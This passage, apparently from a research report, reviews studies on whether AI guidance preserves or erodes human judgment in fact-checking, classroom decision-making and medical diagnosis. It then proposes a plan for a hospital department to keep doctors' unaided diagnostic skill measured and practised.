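Both kinds of AI help worked very well at first but produced no detectable lasting skill. People the AI had guided did no better on new claims than people who had only read the news, although they kept more of the habit of consulting different kinds of evidence. They also did no worse, so this isn't evidence of erosion. This part of the result is fairly secure because the researchers assigned people to the three groups at random.

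The success of the people who searched for themselves is less certain. The researchers recruited them later than the other groups, and only 46% returned after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been the most motivated. Churina and colleagues report that this group stayed ahead even under a pessimistic adjustment for the dropouts, but no such adjustment can correct for recruiting the group separately. It would also be surprising if a few minutes of searching raised accuracy by 16 points ten days later. The searchers could use any tool, and the researchers did not record which ones they used, so some may have asked a chatbot.

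It is also unclear whether the guided mode ever gave a verdict. Churina and colleagues say in one place that it did not, and in another that it did after people had reviewed the evidence. If it did, people could have waited for the verdict.

An AI that left the decision to students did better in one experiment. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) divided 270 secondary-school students into three groups of 90 to study how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the question with an AI that asked for evidence, raised viewpoints they had missed and would not choose for them. Another did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and the third had ordinary lessons.

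Before and after the lessons, each student worked through a decision in seven steps, from defining the problem to monitoring the results, and received a total score between 7 and 28. Students who investigated with the AI gained 5.99 points, those who investigated without it gained 4.63, and those in ordinary lessons gained 2.59. So investigating added about two points to the gain from ordinary lessons, and the AI added about 1.4 more. The AI helped most with planning how to carry out a decision and how to tell whether it was working.

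This task is closer to judgment under uncertainty than most, because the students had to compare options when the evidence couldn't settle the matter. But Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each method, so some of the difference may come from the classes or their teachers, and he reports no later test. No student scored lower on any step in the 1,890 before-and-after comparisons. Some scores normally fall by chance, so the lack of any declines may mean the markers knew which worksheets came second.

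Students who checked the AI's claims against their sources more often also gained more. Checking may have taught them something, or more diligent students may have both checked more and gained more. The two experiments suggest that questioning can help people while they are learning, but neither shows that the benefit lasts. The climate students also had hours of lessons, while a typical session in the fact-checking experiment took 14 minutes.

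Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, proposes a more ambitious system of this kind. The AI would behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the main questions without pushing her towards the tutor's own view. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium, a judgment that further relevant questions would not change. If the doctor believes her patient has a clot, the AI might ask what would explain the fever. If she changes her mind because she can't explain it, the new judgment is her own, even though the AI asked the question.

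Koralus recognises that questions can manipulate people too. A food-delivery app that asks "Have you seen what's most popular today?" may lead a hurried customer to choose something she wouldn't want if she thought about it. He therefore also wants people to control their own systems, keep their conversations private and choose between competing systems. He reports no test of such a system. A doctor with nine minutes per patient would also have little time for a tutorial.

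*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes a "Knowledge-Building Partner" that supports inquiry without claiming authority. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, proposes records of where information came from and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. These proposals are also untested.

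### Organising the work around the AI

A hospital can also have the doctor and the AI assess each case separately. Buijsman and colleagues describe a Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist and an AI each read every mammogram, and a woman had further tests if either reading suggested cancer. Compared with the usual two radiologists, this saved a lot of work and found more cancers. The radiologist still read every scan without seeing the AI's result, so she got as much practice as before. By contrast, in another study they cite, the quality of consultants' work was 23% lower when an AI wrote the first draft.

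Separate reading could also suit the doctor's ward. If she misses 20% of clots, the AI misses 5%, and their misses are independent, they will both miss only 1%. But more patients without clots will get scans, and she will need time to assess every patient fully. The screening study measured how many cancers the pair found, so it is still an inference that the arrangement preserves skill over the years.

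When people and AI have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without the AI, like the training airlines require of pilots. They know of no evidence yet on whether this works for people who use AI. In medicine, treating real patients without the AI would mean more wrong diagnoses, so doctors should practise on past cases, or make their own diagnosis first and have the AI check it before treatment starts.

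Practice can also fail to help if the cases are too easy. A doctor who practises on textbook clots may score 95% every year while losing the ability to recognise unusual ones. The cases should be hard enough that doctors often get them wrong, and some should contain too little evidence for a diagnosis, so that "can't say yet" is the right answer. Doctors also need to find out what each patient had, since people in the experiments on wrong advice were much better at judging a chatbot when they got feedback.

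None of this will work if the hospital punishes doctors for using their own judgment. Buijsman and colleagues report that doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk losing their licences, which makes it very hard to disagree with the system. Hospitals should make overruling the AI as quick as accepting its advice, and set workloads that leave doctors time to check it.

### A plan for the doctor's department

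Suppose the doctor's department has 20 doctors, each diagnosing about 40 patients a week. The software picks one patient in ten at random and hides the AI's list until the doctor has entered her own diagnosis and confidence, or "can't say yet". She can skip this in an emergency. It takes a minute or so per case, or about five minutes a week, and produces 48 first estimates per doctor each quarter, or 960 for the department.

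Once a year, each doctor also works through 40 past cases that she hasn't seen. Ten come with no AI suggestion, 20 with a correct one and 10 with a wrong one. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial took ten or eleven minutes per case, so 40 cases would take about seven hours, which the hospital should count as working time. Each year's cases should be new but equally difficult.

| What the department records | How often it reviews this | Result that prompts a change | Change |
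|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in first estimates, and how many were right | Quarterly | Average confidence is more than 5 points above accuracy | Show doctors their own records every month |
| Diagnoses that doctors changed after seeing the AI's list | Quarterly | For some type of case, more changes did harm than good | Investigate, and hide the list for that type meanwhile |
| Time spent on each entry, and its wording | Quarterly | More than a fifth took under ten seconds or repeat a stock phrase | Ask less often and free more time |
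| Accuracy on past cases with no suggestion | Yearly | A fall of 8 points or more | Ask for first estimates on one case in three, and practise the kinds of case that got worse |
| Wrong and right suggestions rejected | Yearly | The share of wrong ones rejected falls by 10 points or more | Find out whether knowledge or routine is to blame |

The yearly thresholds come from the margins of error. With 200 unaided answers a year and accuracy of about 80%, a change of less than 8 points could easily be chance. For 200 wrong suggestions, of which doctors catch about 60%, the figure is nearly 10 points. The other thresholds are judgment calls, and the department should adjust them with experience. It should use these numbers only to assess the whole group, because ten cases a year are far too few to judge one doctor.

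In half of the 30 cases that have a suggestion, doctors should answer before seeing it, as in the wrong-advice test. This helps show whether the problem is their knowledge or their routine. If they catch fewer mistakes only when they see the suggestion first, the department should hide the list until they have answered. If they catch fewer either way, they need to relearn some medicine. The department should also check whether they reject more correct suggestions.

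Doctors will record honest doubts only if nobody uses those doubts against them. The department should keep individual entries away from managers who decide pay and staffing, as the radiation oncology team did with its notes.

If unaided scores hold steady for three years, the doctors' first estimates may be the reason. Before dropping the estimates altogether, the department could stop asking half of the doctors for them, chosen by lottery, and keep testing everyone. With only ten doctors in each half, it would notice only a large difference, so it would be better to run the comparison with other hospitals.
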